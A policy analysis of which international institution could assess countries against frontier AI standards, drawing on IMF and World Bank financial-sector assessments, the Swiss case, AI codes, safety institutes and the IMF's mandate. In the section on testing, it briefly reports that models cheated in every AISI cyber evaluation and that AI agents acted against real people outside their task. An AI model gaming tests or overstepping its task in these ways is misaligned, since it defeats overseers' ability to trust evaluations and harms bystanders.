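# Which Universal Institution Could Assess Countries Against Frontier AI Standards?

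## How country assessments work, and four tests for choosing an assessor

A country assessment is a judgement of how far a state's laws, regulators and everyday practice meet a written standard. International bodies carry out such assessments in banking, aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering, but no organisation does so for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of developers, most of them in the United States and China, make these systems. Those developers and a few governments write most of the rules.

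Finance faced a similar gap and filled it, imperfectly, by splitting the work. Specialist bodies wrote most of the standards, and a small group of states, acting through their regulators and central bankers, wrote the one for banking supervision. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors economies and lends to governments in trouble, and the World Bank, which lends for development, then assessed countries against those standards. Both have nearly worldwide membership. A club is a small group of states that writes standards without involving the states that will later have to follow them. A conduit is an institution with wide membership that assesses countries against standards somebody else wrote. Splitting the work this way lets a few expert governments agree on a demanding text, which the conduit can then apply to countries that the club has no standing to inspect.

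Besides the IMF and the World Bank, the candidates for assessing countries against frontier AI standards are the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecommunications agency), UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture), the OECD (a group of mostly rich states that compares its members' policies) and other parts of the United Nations.

The financial arrangement grew out of the emerging-market crises of the 1990s. In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank started the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), an in-depth review of a country's whole financial sector. The IMF conducts these reviews alone in advanced economies and jointly with the Bank in developing ones, as its *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)* page explains. The two institutions also issue Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSCs), each assessing how far one country meets one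 standard. By the end of 2016 this work had produced 1,676 reports and related papers on 177 countries, 94% of the IMF's membership, according to the IMF's *2017 Joint Review of the Standards and Codes Initiative* (2017). IMF staff noted in *Scope and Focus of the 2017 Review of the Standards and Codes* (2017) that the number of formal ROSCs had dropped sharply by then, but the IMF still produces some, including one on Cambodia's economic data in 2026.

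### States, companies and models

Before a developer releases a new model, an AI security institute (a government body that tests frontier models) can run the model and measure what it will help a user do. An auditor can visit the company and check whether its staff followed their own safety procedures. A country assessor instead checks whether the state has a law under which somebody can demand those tests, a regulator with staff who can understand the results, and a record of acting on bad ones.

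*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) bases its proposal on this distinction. An international organisation would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)", while domestic regulators would continue to deal with local developers. This should reassure governments that fear an international inspector might take a laboratory's secrets abroad.

Banking shows that a country can have plenty of company audits and still supervise badly. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, relies heavily on private audit firms to check banks. *Switzerland* (Seal and O'Doherty, 2025), the IMF's assessment of Swiss banking supervision, concluded that these audits are not supervision. An auditor can confirm that a control exists but cannot deal with managers who run the bank badly, and focuses more on current compliance than on future risk. Seal and O'Doherty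 wanted FINMA to send its own staff into more banks and eventually stop relying on the audits.

### The financial template in six steps

The process begins with a club writing a standard. In banking, the club is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members are regulators and central bankers from the G20 economies and some other countries, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Basel Committee Bolsters Rules for Supervising Banks, Non-Bank Sector* (2024). The Committee first published its Core Principles in 1997. It approved the latest revision in February 2024, and a wider conference of banking supervisors endorsed it that April. Non-member countries, the IMF and the World Bank gave feedback, according to the IMF's *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (2024), but the members decided. Yet the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective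 banking supervision* (2024) presents the 29 principles as "universally applicable". The document also sets out how countries should be assessed against them, and includes a chapter on how IMF and World Bank staff should structure their assessment reports.

Recognition comes second. The boards of the IMF and the World Bank have endorsed standards in 12 areas, from banking supervision to accounting. IMF staff developed the ones on data and transparency, but other bodies wrote most of the rest, according to the IMF's *Standards & Codes* (2025). In July 2017, for example, the IMF's Executive Board endorsed a standard for winding up failing financial institutions, written by the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis. The endorsement applied to banks and included the method for assessing countries against the standard. Governments with no seat on the Financial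 Stability Board thus backed the standard through the IMF's directors, who represent all its member countries.

In the third step, assessors visit the country. The Swiss mission lasted three weeks, from 22 October to 11 November 2024, and the two-person team for banking supervision was Katharine Seal of the IMF and Jane O'Doherty, an outside expert. Before making any judgments, they had a self-assessment from the Swiss authorities and answers to further questionnaires. They met officials from the regulator, the finance ministry and the central bank, then auditors and bankers, and they read supervisory files in confidence. According to FINMA's *International affairs*, the wider FSAP ran from May 2024 to September 2025 and required several hundred pages of replies from the regulator.

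Next, the assessors grade the country on each principle. "Compliant" means no significant deficiencies. "Largely compliant" allows minor shortcomings that leave no material risk unaddressed. "Materially noncompliant" means severe shortcomings despite formal rules, and "noncompliant" means the country has not substantially implemented the principle or that supervision plainly fails. A fifth category covers principles that do not apply. Each principle has a list of criteria, but the assessors do not simply count how many a country meets. Seal and O'Doherty call the exercise qualitative and advise readers to give more weight to the comments than to the grade.

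Principle 11, on corrective and sanctioning powers, is an example. It requires a supervisor to act early against unsafe practices, with a range of tools it can use at its discretion. The assessors wrote out their findings under each of nine criteria. FINMA did reasonably well on the first, which concerns raising problems with a bank's management. Its staff hold meetings, send letters, demand progress reports and escalate when a bank delays. The problems began with the second criterion, under which a supervisor should be able to step in when it judges a bank's conduct unsafe, even if the bank has broken no rule. Swiss law lets FINMA act on violations and on "other irregularities", but FINMA had never relied on the latter against a bank, and nobody knew whether a court would accept it.

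Even when FINMA did act, a bank could freeze the measure by appealing. FINMA could lift the freeze, but a court could restore it. One systemically important bank contested an extra capital charge in this way from 2016 to 2024, and lost. FINMA also had no power to impose fines. The assessors graded the principle materially noncompliant, mainly because FINMA could not show that it had used its limited corrective powers effectively. They recommended giving FINMA powers to act before any breach and with immediate effect, including powers to restrict a bank's activities, stop payments to shareholders, replace managers and impose fines.

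The assessors graded Switzerland compliant on 11 of the 29 principles, largely compliant on 10 and materially noncompliant on 8. The Swiss authorities objected strongly. They agreed that FINMA needed more power but argued that the grade ignored the substantial powers it already had, that courts usually side with it, and that the assessors had corrected factual errors without revisiting the grades. They added that the IMF's 2014 assessment had found a high level of compliance, and that Swiss rules had tightened since. The assessors reply that the standard itself became stricter in 2024, so the old and new grades are not directly comparable.

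Switzerland got good marks in 2014, but nine years later Credit Suisse, one of its two global banks, collapsed into a state-backed takeover. The 2019 FSAP team had warned about one of the weaknesses, FINMA's shrinking ability to spell out what it expects of banks. Still, good marks did not rule out disaster even in a field with decades of supervisory experience, and nobody should expect more of a first round of grades for AI regulators.

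The fifth step is a report. At the end of the last visit, the FSAP team gives the authorities a confidential paper, and IMF staff then write a summary assessment for the Executive Board to discuss. Publication is presumed but voluntary. Governments also decide whether to publish a ROSC, and according to an older IMF note, *Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes*, about 74% were published. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished reports contain the worst results, though a government with a bad report clearly has more reason to withhold it.

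The last part of the template, the reaction to the reports, is the weakest. The designers hoped that investors would read the reports and charge badly supervised countries more to borrow. Rating agencies make some use of ROSCs, but the IMF acknowledged "weak uptake by market participants" in its 2017 review. The link to IMF and World Bank lending was firmer. The previous review, in 2011, found that the reports fed into the two institutions' financial assistance better than into the IMF's routine monitoring of economies.

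Switzerland was not asking for a loan, so any effect the report had came through domestic politics. In *FSAP report 2025 by the International Monetary Fund*, FINMA welcomed the call for greater legal powers and noted that it largely matched what the Swiss government and a parliamentary inquiry already wanted. The assessment gave reformers useful support, but it is hard to credit it with the reform because a bank failure had already shown the need for it.

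### Who holds the pen

Country assessments differ greatly in how independent the assessor is. In a self-assessment, the country supplies the answers and agrees to the published text. In a peer review, other states carry out the work or approve the result. In an outside audit, assessors who do not work for the government gather their own evidence and decide the grades. The FSAP comes closest to an outside audit, although it starts from a self-assessment and goes to a board of member states at the end. In the Swiss case, the grades stood despite the government's dissent, which fills the last pages of the report.

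The Basel Committee also runs peer reviews, which check whether its members have put specific Basel rules into national law. In December 2025 it found the United Kingdom "largely compliant", the second-highest grade, on two of those rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee publishes assessment reports on the implementation of its global standards* (2025). Switzerland had received the same grade on the same two rules in 2023, and a year later the IMF's assessors found that it had not dealt with the findings behind the grade. These grades are not fully comparable with the IMF's eight poor marks, because the peers looked at particular rules and the IMF team looked at supervision as a whole. But peers have a reason to be lenient, because each will be reviewed in turn. In October 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) renamed its third grade from "materially non-compliant" to the milder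 "partially non-compliant", giving clarity as the reason.

### Four tests for an assessor

Institutions tend to describe their role in AI generously, so the tests for choosing among them need answers that an outsider can look up.

Mandate is what an institution's founding treaty and its members' decisions allow it to examine. The test is whether the institution could assess a country's oversight of frontier AI without a treaty change, judging by the treaty text, board decisions and what it has already done under them. The IMF did not need a new treaty to assess banking supervision, because its lawyers classify standards assessments as technical services, which its existing articles permit. A mandate may also cover only part of a subject. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, told G20 finance ministers in August 2026 that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate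 concern" for the financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). A financial body can clearly examine whether banks are ready for AI-driven attacks, but it is much less clear whether it can examine how a government oversees the model's developer.

Universality depends on how many states belong and, above all, on whether the states that host frontier developers do. A body with 180 members but without the United States or China would miss the countries that matter most. Membership lists show which states belong, but those states must also let assessors in. The FSAP has a respectable record on access, with China, Canada, France and India all on its 2025 schedule. It helps that the review is compulsory for the largest financial centres. According to TaxGuru (2025), which reprints a press release from India's securities regulator, 32 jurisdictions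 must undergo it every five years and another 15 every ten. It is voluntary for everyone else.

Technical competence means having the staff, access and methods to judge whether a state's oversight works. An assessor needs someone on staff who can read a safety evaluation of a frontier model and say whether the regulator was right to rely on it. Readers can check this in staff lists, job advertisements and the names on past reports. The team can be small. Two people graded Swiss banking supervision, but they were specialists who had a long, detailed method to follow and confidential files to read. A questionnaire that a ministry fills in from its published strategy requires none of that, so it reveals little.

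Leverage is what a country loses by refusing or failing an assessment. After a bad report, a lender may make a loan depend on reforms, investors may become wary, or trading partners may close a market. Often little happens. If a country delays a mandatory FSAP by more than 18 months, the visible sanction is that the IMF (2026) names it on a published list.

### Why no institution passes all four easily

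Wide membership tends to weaken standards, because a text that every state must agree on will rarely demand much more than the least willing state already does. The conduit model avoids this by leaving the drafting to a club, but the pressure to weaken the standard returns when assessors apply it to very different countries. The Basel Committee's solution is proportionality, which means that supervision should match the size and complexity of the banks in question. The Committee insists that this must not dilute the standard. Proportionality is sensible for a country with a few small banks, or for one with no AI developer of its own, but a powerful state can also invoke it to argue that the standard should be interpreted differently for its institutions. Switzerland argued along these lines in its response to the IMF, when it discussed its federal structure and legal tradition.

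An assessor tends to have more leverage over states that need money. A government negotiating a loan has to take the lender's views on bank supervision seriously, while a rich one can treat them as advice. *IMF publishes 2025 Financial System Stability Assessment for Canada*, a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, argued that one of the IMF's recommendations did not suit a parliamentary democracy and that Canada did not need to rewrite its banking law merely to align more closely with the Basel principles. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, because the states that host the leading developers are not the ones seeking loans.

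Trager and colleagues would use market access instead of loans as leverage. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold specialised chips from those countries. This threat would put pressure on rich states. It would also require large economies to shut out a major AI supplier, at some cost to themselves, based on an assessor's grade.

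A universal body would also face a more mundane problem in finding competent assessors. The IMF's 2017 review found that some financial standards had become more technical after the 2008 crisis and that assessments now took more work from both staff and governments, while the IMF's overall output declined. People who can judge a frontier safety evaluation are scarcer than bank supervisors, and many of them work for the developers or for the security institutes of a few governments. A universal body could borrow them, but it would then be sending experts from the club's own members to grade everybody else, and a conduit is meant to avoid giving that impression.

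## What frontier AI standards exist, and what an assessor would check

Assessors need a text to apply. The Basel principles set out what a country's bank supervisor must be able to do. Frontier AI has about half a dozen comparable texts, but most of them are addressed to companies. An assessor using one of these could check whether a country's developers had signed it, but would then have very little to ask the government.

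### Texts addressed to companies

The most detailed standard is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, governments and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which binds any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Signatories promise to assess severe risks before release and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They also promise to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Commission has been able to fine developers under the Act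 since August 2026.

These rules are demanding and backed by a real regulator, but it is hard to say which country an assessor would grade against them. The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, so a team assessing France, where the developer Mistral is based, would soon have to examine the Commission in Brussels. The IMF met the same problem in banking and in 2018 reviewed the euro area as a whole. An AI assessor could treat the EU the same way, but it would still need a text setting out what a regulator must do.

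The Hiroshima code of conduct is older and entirely voluntary. The G7 governments agreed on it in October 2023 as a list of eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including outside testing and sharing information about incidents. Companies can describe how they apply it through a reporting framework that the OECD runs, but governments do not report through it.

Companies have also made their own promises. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, agreeing to publish policies for handling severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research institute METR, reports that four more had signed by December 2025 and that twelve of the twenty had published policies. The main penalty for the other eight was a worse reputation. The latest promise is a voluntary safety pact that President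 Trump unveiled in late September 2026 after meeting the heads of several leading developers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Counting the signatures on any of these documents would show an assessor little about how a state supervises the signatories.

### Texts addressed to governments

At a ministerial meeting hosted by the United States in September 2026, the G20 agreed on the Carolina principles, which guide governments on all emerging technologies. Governments should fund basic research, help turn discoveries into products and encourage adoption, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). They should also rely on existing rules for each sector where they can, and write new ones only for "novel considerations".

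An assessor could grade a country against these principles, but a country with no oversight of frontier AI might score very well. The principles also do not clearly forbid such oversight. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, cited drone deliveries as a case that needed new regulation because the aviation rules had not anticipated them. A government could make the same argument for compulsory testing of frontier models.

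Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants something closer to a safety standard. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four elements, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
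- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

An assessor could use the second and third elements, because they are regulatory duties like those states already impose on airlines and drug companies. The fourth is an aspiration. The first is the most important and the hardest to grade. Nobody can yet show that a very capable system will stay under control, so grading states on this element now would mostly reward them for confident paperwork. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*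 (2026).

The Compact is still a proposal. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham is aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, and that he conceded governments might have to start on some safeguards sooner. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which should make the proposal easier to judge. But the Compact needs the consent of the same governments that had agreed, three months earlier, to reserve new regulation for special cases. Britain is also asking for commitments that its own law does not contain, and it has no timetable for a dedicated AI law.

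The AI security institutes have been working together on the narrower problem of how to test a model properly. Their network, founded in 2024, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, as listed in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In July 2026 they completed their first guidance document on best practice. It is written for people who run tests, so an assessor could use it to judge whether a country's testers are competent, but it would not help in a country that has no testers.

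Of these groups, the network looks most like an early Basel Committee, because it is small and expert and has started by working on methods. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that such institutes were well placed to shape standards because they combine technical staff with government status. The paper compared three possible memberships: the signatories of a Seoul summit declaration, a group that included both the United States and China, and a globally inclusive one. The actual network is closest to the first. China belongs to the Basel Committee but not to this network, although it has set up its own institute.

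### Turning a company's duty into a state's duty

A rule for developers becomes a standard for countries only if it specifies what the government must have in place. RAND's study of compliance regimes for AI security covered institutional capacity, security requirements, verification of compliance, and enforcement. The texts for companies mostly cover requirements, so a standard for countries has to add the other three.

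Incident reporting shows how much drafting it takes to turn a commitment by developers into a standard for states. The EU code, the Hiroshima code and the Compact all include some form of the provision that developers should report serious incidents. A version for states would have to require a law that defines a serious incident, sets a deadline and names the office that receives the report. That office would need staff who can understand what went wrong, authority to demand the developer's records, and a penalty for failing to report. The assessor would then ask to see the reports. If a country hosts a large developer and its regulator has received no reports in two years, the assessor would have to find out whether there were no incidents or they went unreported.

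*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the UK's own arrangements that an assessor could restate as requirements and grade countries against. The UK has no definition of acceptable risk, no statutory power to obtain access to models, no independent verification of safety claims and no compulsory incident reporting. It does not require proof of safety before release, and nobody has the power to halt a deployment. The report also found weak controls on models that companies use internally before release, too few safeguards for irreversible releases, inadequate routes to compensation, and poor protection for whistleblowers.

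Britain would do badly on them, even though its government testers are among the best in the world. The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

The United States has a similar problem on a larger scale. According to the newsletter The Default State, an executive order asks federal agencies to arrange voluntary cybersecurity tests of frontier models before release, within a thirty-day window, but specifies that it does not authorize mandatory permits. The newsletter adds that large American developers may not feel free to refuse, which may well be true. An assessor would still have to mark the arrangement down because it depends on goodwill, which can end, though an American official could argue that the tests matter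 more than their legal basis.

California has gone further than the federal government. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to a state agency, but it does not require independent testing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state. California is not a country and cannot sign up to an international assessment, so the federal government's grade would depend partly on a law it did not write.

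A federal regulator would make the grading simpler. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, proposes one that would set safety standards for frontier developers and could never lower them. States could still pass stricter laws, and the scheme would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress passed something like this, an assessor could then examine an American regulator in roughly the way the IMF examined FINMA.

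### Who can tell a good test from a bad one

Outside the developers, most people who can interpret a safety evaluation work for the government institutes or for a few specialist firms and non-profits. AISI is the leading institute. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have shared models with it before release. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before launching the model in 2025.

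Several national institutes, including the American one, also use AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). AISI signed cooperation agreements with Australia and Germany in 2026, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says its findings inform daily work with companies, security agencies and foreign partners. A universal institution that wanted to borrow assessors would probably start with AISI.

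The AI Security Institute's plan of October 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, shows the limits of that role. The institute proposes to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but it does not seek to mandate requirements for them. The paper says that rapid progress has outpaced several of the methods used to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The plan may well produce the best technical text available, but that text will again be about what companies should do.

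AISI's American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and appears in AISI's October plan as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest name matches the Trump administration's decision, announced in September, to call AI "Super Intelligence" in official use. The centre evaluates models, sometimes with AISI. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the two published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. CEPA notes that the US government has also run a classified benchmarking process since June. A foreign assessor would presumably never see the results.

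Even AISI can lose access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had changed its mind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Britain is a close intelligence ally and has tested models for three years, so a UN agency or a development bank could hardly expect better treatment. A sensible assessment would therefore not depend on its staff having access to the models.

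An AI assessor could read a regulator's test reports instead of testing models itself, as the IMF's team read FINMA's files. But the assessor has to know how tests go wrong. AISI found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations in 2026, and it has also shown that a model's measured ability changes with the amount of computing it may use during the test. A certificate that a model was tested and found safe therefore means little without details of the testing.

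Testing can itself cause harm. During a cyber evaluation that the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and redesigned tests, and could resume most of the work by 1 October. An assessor should therefore hesitate before recommending that every country set up its own testing laboratory.

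### Two main hosts and some 190 countries

Most countries would have little for an assessor to test. The British committee found that companies based in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, both closed models and those with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Of the twelve companies METR lists as having published safety policies, nine are American, counting Google DeepMind with its parent company, and the others are from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. None is Chinese, yet AISI found in 2026 that two recent Chinese open models matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

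Large computing sites are similarly concentrated. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they tracked, and China about 15%. These figures are a rough guide, because they describe March 2025 and the data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. Some states with no leading developer host large sites. These states would matter a great deal under a standard on training or chip security, but less under one on model release.

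An institution that assessed some 190 countries would find frontier developers in only two, the United States and China, or three if it counted Britain because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Its credibility would depend on those two or three reports. The list of jurisdictions that must accept a regular FSAP is long enough that the programme doesn't depend on any single government. An equivalent list for AI would be very short, and the United States and China would be hard to compel.

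The remaining countries are still worth assessing because their hospitals, banks and ministries use the models, and some failures will show up there first. If nobody in those countries collects incident reports, the developers and their home regulators will learn about them late or not at all.

### The test case

The candidate institutions are easier to compare if each is given the same small task of assessing countries against one standard. That standard, built from the second and third elements of the Manchester Compact, is that "a state must require independent testing of frontier models before release and the reporting of serious incidents."

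Country A hosts a frontier developer. Country B has none and only uses the models, some through foreign companies' online services and some by downloading open weights. Both governments say they take AI safety seriously, but saying so does not affect their grades. An assessor would ask the two countries for the following.

| What the assessor examines | Country A, which hosts a developer | Country B, which uses the models |
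|---|---|---|
| Law | A statute that makes testing a condition of release, says which models count as frontier, and defines a serious incident | A law or purchasing rule that obliges suppliers to show proof of independent testing, and a duty on suppliers and major users to report incidents |
| Regulator | A named authority with its own budget, and staff who can challenge a developer's evaluation | A named office, perhaps inside an existing cyber or telecoms agency, with somebody who can read a foreign test report |
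| Independence | Contracts and funding records showing that the tester does not depend on the developer's approval | Reasons for trusting the foreign tester, and an agreement to receive its results |
| Powers | Authority to obtain the model, delay its release, demand records and impose fines | Authority to question local suppliers, suspend public use and warn the public |
| Record of testing | Full files on several recent releases, including what the testers found and what the developer changed | Examples of purchases where the office asked for test results, and what it did when none arrived |
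| Record of incidents | The log of reports, the time each took to arrive, and the follow-up | The log of local reports, and proof that the office passed serious ones to the developer or its home regulator |

In country A, the assessor would spend most of the time on the files. The assessor could pick two or three releases and follow each from the developer's first notice to the regulator's decision, checking whether the testers got the version that the public later used, whether they had enough time with it, and whether anybody delayed the release if they found a serious problem. The assessor would also talk separately to the developer, the testers and outside researchers. Some of the files would contain trade secrets or details useful to attackers, so country A would want strict rules on who could read them and where.

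Suppose country A's developer has voluntarily submitted every model for testing for three years, but no law requires it to. A fails the testing half of the standard as worded, because the state must *require* the tests. On the banking scale, "materially noncompliant" seems about right, and the assessor could describe the developer's good practice in the comments. Country A would object, with some justification, but a lower standard would give the same grade to a state that can stop a dangerous release and one that can only ask the developer not to go ahead.

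For Country B, a small state with no developer, the assessor should apply the testing half proportionately. B may rely on tests done elsewhere, provided that its law lets it ask for the results and somebody in B reads them. Marking the testing half "not applicable" would exempt nearly every country in the world, and failing B for having no laboratory would be absurd. The incident half should apply to B in full.

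Even on this reading, B is still affected by decisions in A. If A refuses an assessment, B has no independent ground for trusting A's testers, and an honest assessor would have to say so in B's report. Open weights add to the problem because a company in B can download a model without buying it. B's rules would then have to cover the local company that deploys the model, since the original developer may have no office, customer or contract in B.

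The standard also misses internal use, because it refers to testing "before release" and developers now use unreleased models to build the next ones. AISI told Burnham there was evidence that this is speeding up development, in a letter he read to MPs (session transcribed in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Country A could therefore earn full marks while its developer ran an untested model inside the company for months. A serious standard would also cover internal use, as the British committee recommends, but it would require far more access than most governments now have.

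## The International Monetary Fund

The IMF has 191 member countries, including the United States and China, and it already sends staff to examine how their governments work. The legal basis of a visit determines whether those staff could look at a government's oversight of frontier AI. The three possible bases differ in what the IMF may ask about and whether the country can refuse.

### Three legal routes

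Article IV of the IMF's founding treaty requires every member to consult with the Fund about its economic and financial policy. Usually once a year, a team of IMF economists visits the member's finance ministry and central bank, then writes a report for the Executive Board. The member must supply the information the Fund needs, but it can ignore the Fund's advice.

Article V lets the IMF provide technical services to members that request them, if the services fit its monetary and financial purposes. These services cannot impose any obligation on a member without its consent. The IMF conducts assessments against standards under this article, as well as the FSAP in most countries. For the countries with the largest financial sectors, the Board moved the core of the FSAP under Article IV in 2010, so they can no longer refuse it. That core covers the main threats to financial stability, the policies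 for containing them and the arrangements for a crisis. An assessment of frontier AI oversight would be a principle-by-principle grading like the one Switzerland received, which is still voluntary even for these countries.

The third route is lending. A government that borrows from the IMF agrees to conditions, which IMF guidelines limit to measures critical to the loan programme's goals. These conditions should normally fall within the IMF's core areas, such as budgets, exchange rates and the financial system. Loans give the IMF its greatest power, but only over some of its members. It provided financing to 39 countries in the six months before April 2026, according to its report *The Managing Director's Global Policy Agenda* (2026).

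### The macro-critical test

An Article IV team could in principle ask about almost anything that affects an economy, so the IMF limits what teams cover. *The IMF and Climate Change* (2026), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, explains that the IMF's 2012 Integrated Surveillance Decision tied these consultations to a criterion called macro-criticality. *Prioritizing Energy Transition in IMF Surveillance* (Segal and Peraldi Decitre, 2026) quotes the 2022 staff guidance, under which teams should examine a policy only to the extent that it significantly affects the country's domestic stability or its balance of payments (its transactions with the rest of the world), now or in the future.

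For a newer subject such as climate, the team first identifies a risk and how it would affect the budget, foreign trade, the banks or the wider economy. It then reviews the government's policies and analyses their likely effects and cost. It should give advice only where the IMF has expertise. The guidance leaves much of this to staff judgment and sets no formal checklist.

The AI industry easily passes this test in the United States, where investment in data centres is large enough to affect growth and share prices. It is harder to show that a law on testing models passes. The team would have to argue that a dangerous release is more likely without the law, that it would lead to something like a wave of attacks on banks, and that the attacks would be serious enough to damage the economy. Each step is plausible, and Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, lists "unsettling incidents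 involving frontier models" among the events that could threaten financial stability. But nobody can reliably quantify the whole chain, and the IMF has little expertise in judging how the law would affect the likelihood of a dangerous release.

The IMF has sometimes covered a subject in its surveillance without quantifying it. In its chapter on *Surveillance*, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that many reports implied a gap between a country's emissions and its targets but did not measure it. Staff and governments told the evaluators that macro-criticality was a useful, flexible principle but difficult to apply. Because the test is so loose, which subjects the IMF covers depends heavily on what its members and management want.

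### How climate got in, and what happened next

The IMF published its first working paper on climate in January 1990, but the Executive Board did not adopt a climate strategy until July 2021. *The IMF and the Green Transition* connects the change to the politics of the pandemic recovery, when the Biden administration and the European Union were promoting green investment. In April 2022 the Board created the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office. The trust offers long-term loans to poorer and more vulnerable members that undertake reforms, including on climate. The Board did this without amending the treaty, and it could presumably do the same for AI.

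Climate coverage spread quickly through the Article IV reports. The evaluators used language models to sort every passage on climate, and counted a report's coverage as material if at least five passages went beyond a passing mention. The share of reports meeting that threshold reached almost 80% in 2022. Much of the discussion was thin, since passing mentions made up more than half of all the passages. Staff said they had felt some pressure to bring climate up.

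The IMF's treatment of large emitters is the closest parallel to frontier AI, because these countries' policies affect everyone else. A 2021 review concluded that no single large emitter's weak policies could significantly disturb the international monetary system. Staff could therefore leave out emitters' contribution to global efforts, although the IMF "strongly encouraged" them to cover it for the 20 largest. That list comes to 23 countries plus the EU, so full coverage would have meant about 12% of Article IV reports. Fewer than 1% of the reports since 2021 have covered the subject materially.

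Frontier AI has a better claim to the IMF's attention than climate in one respect, because one country's failure to stop a single release could expose banks all over the world within days, whereas no country can change the climate alone. An IMF team could therefore argue that a host country's testing rules concern other members too. Under the 2012 decision, it could raise such spillovers and suggest other policies, but it could not require the country to change its policies for the sake of other members.

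In April 2025 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, accused the IMF of mission creep and complained that it spent too much time on climate, gender and social issues. Material coverage of climate fell to under 50% of Article IV reports that year. The Evaluation Office attributes the decline to the lower priority some governments gave climate, weaker signals from inside the IMF, and a management drive to make reports narrower. Climate coverage linked to budgets and taxes, the area the IMF knows best, dropped from about 53% of reports in 2024 to 28% in 2025.

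The United States had allies in wanting less climate work and a narrower reading of the IMF's mandate. Members holding about a third of the IMF's quotas, the subscriptions that largely determine votes, took this position, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office reports, while the United States holds only about 17%. They were still a minority. When the Board discussed the evaluation in May 2026, most directors agreed that the climate work had been highly valuable, according to *The Chair's Summing Up* (2026), published by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office. In the office's survey, 89% of country authorities said the coverage had improved their understanding of the issues. The climate work shrank by almost half even though most of the membership evidently approved of it.

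Even a subject that passes the test may not influence the rest of the IMF's advice. The Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026) cites a December 2025 evaluation that found the IMF did not consistently build climate, inequality and other "macro-critical" issues into its work on budgets and debt. The Project is a campaigning group and a long-standing critic of the IMF, but here it is reporting the findings of the IMF's own evaluators.

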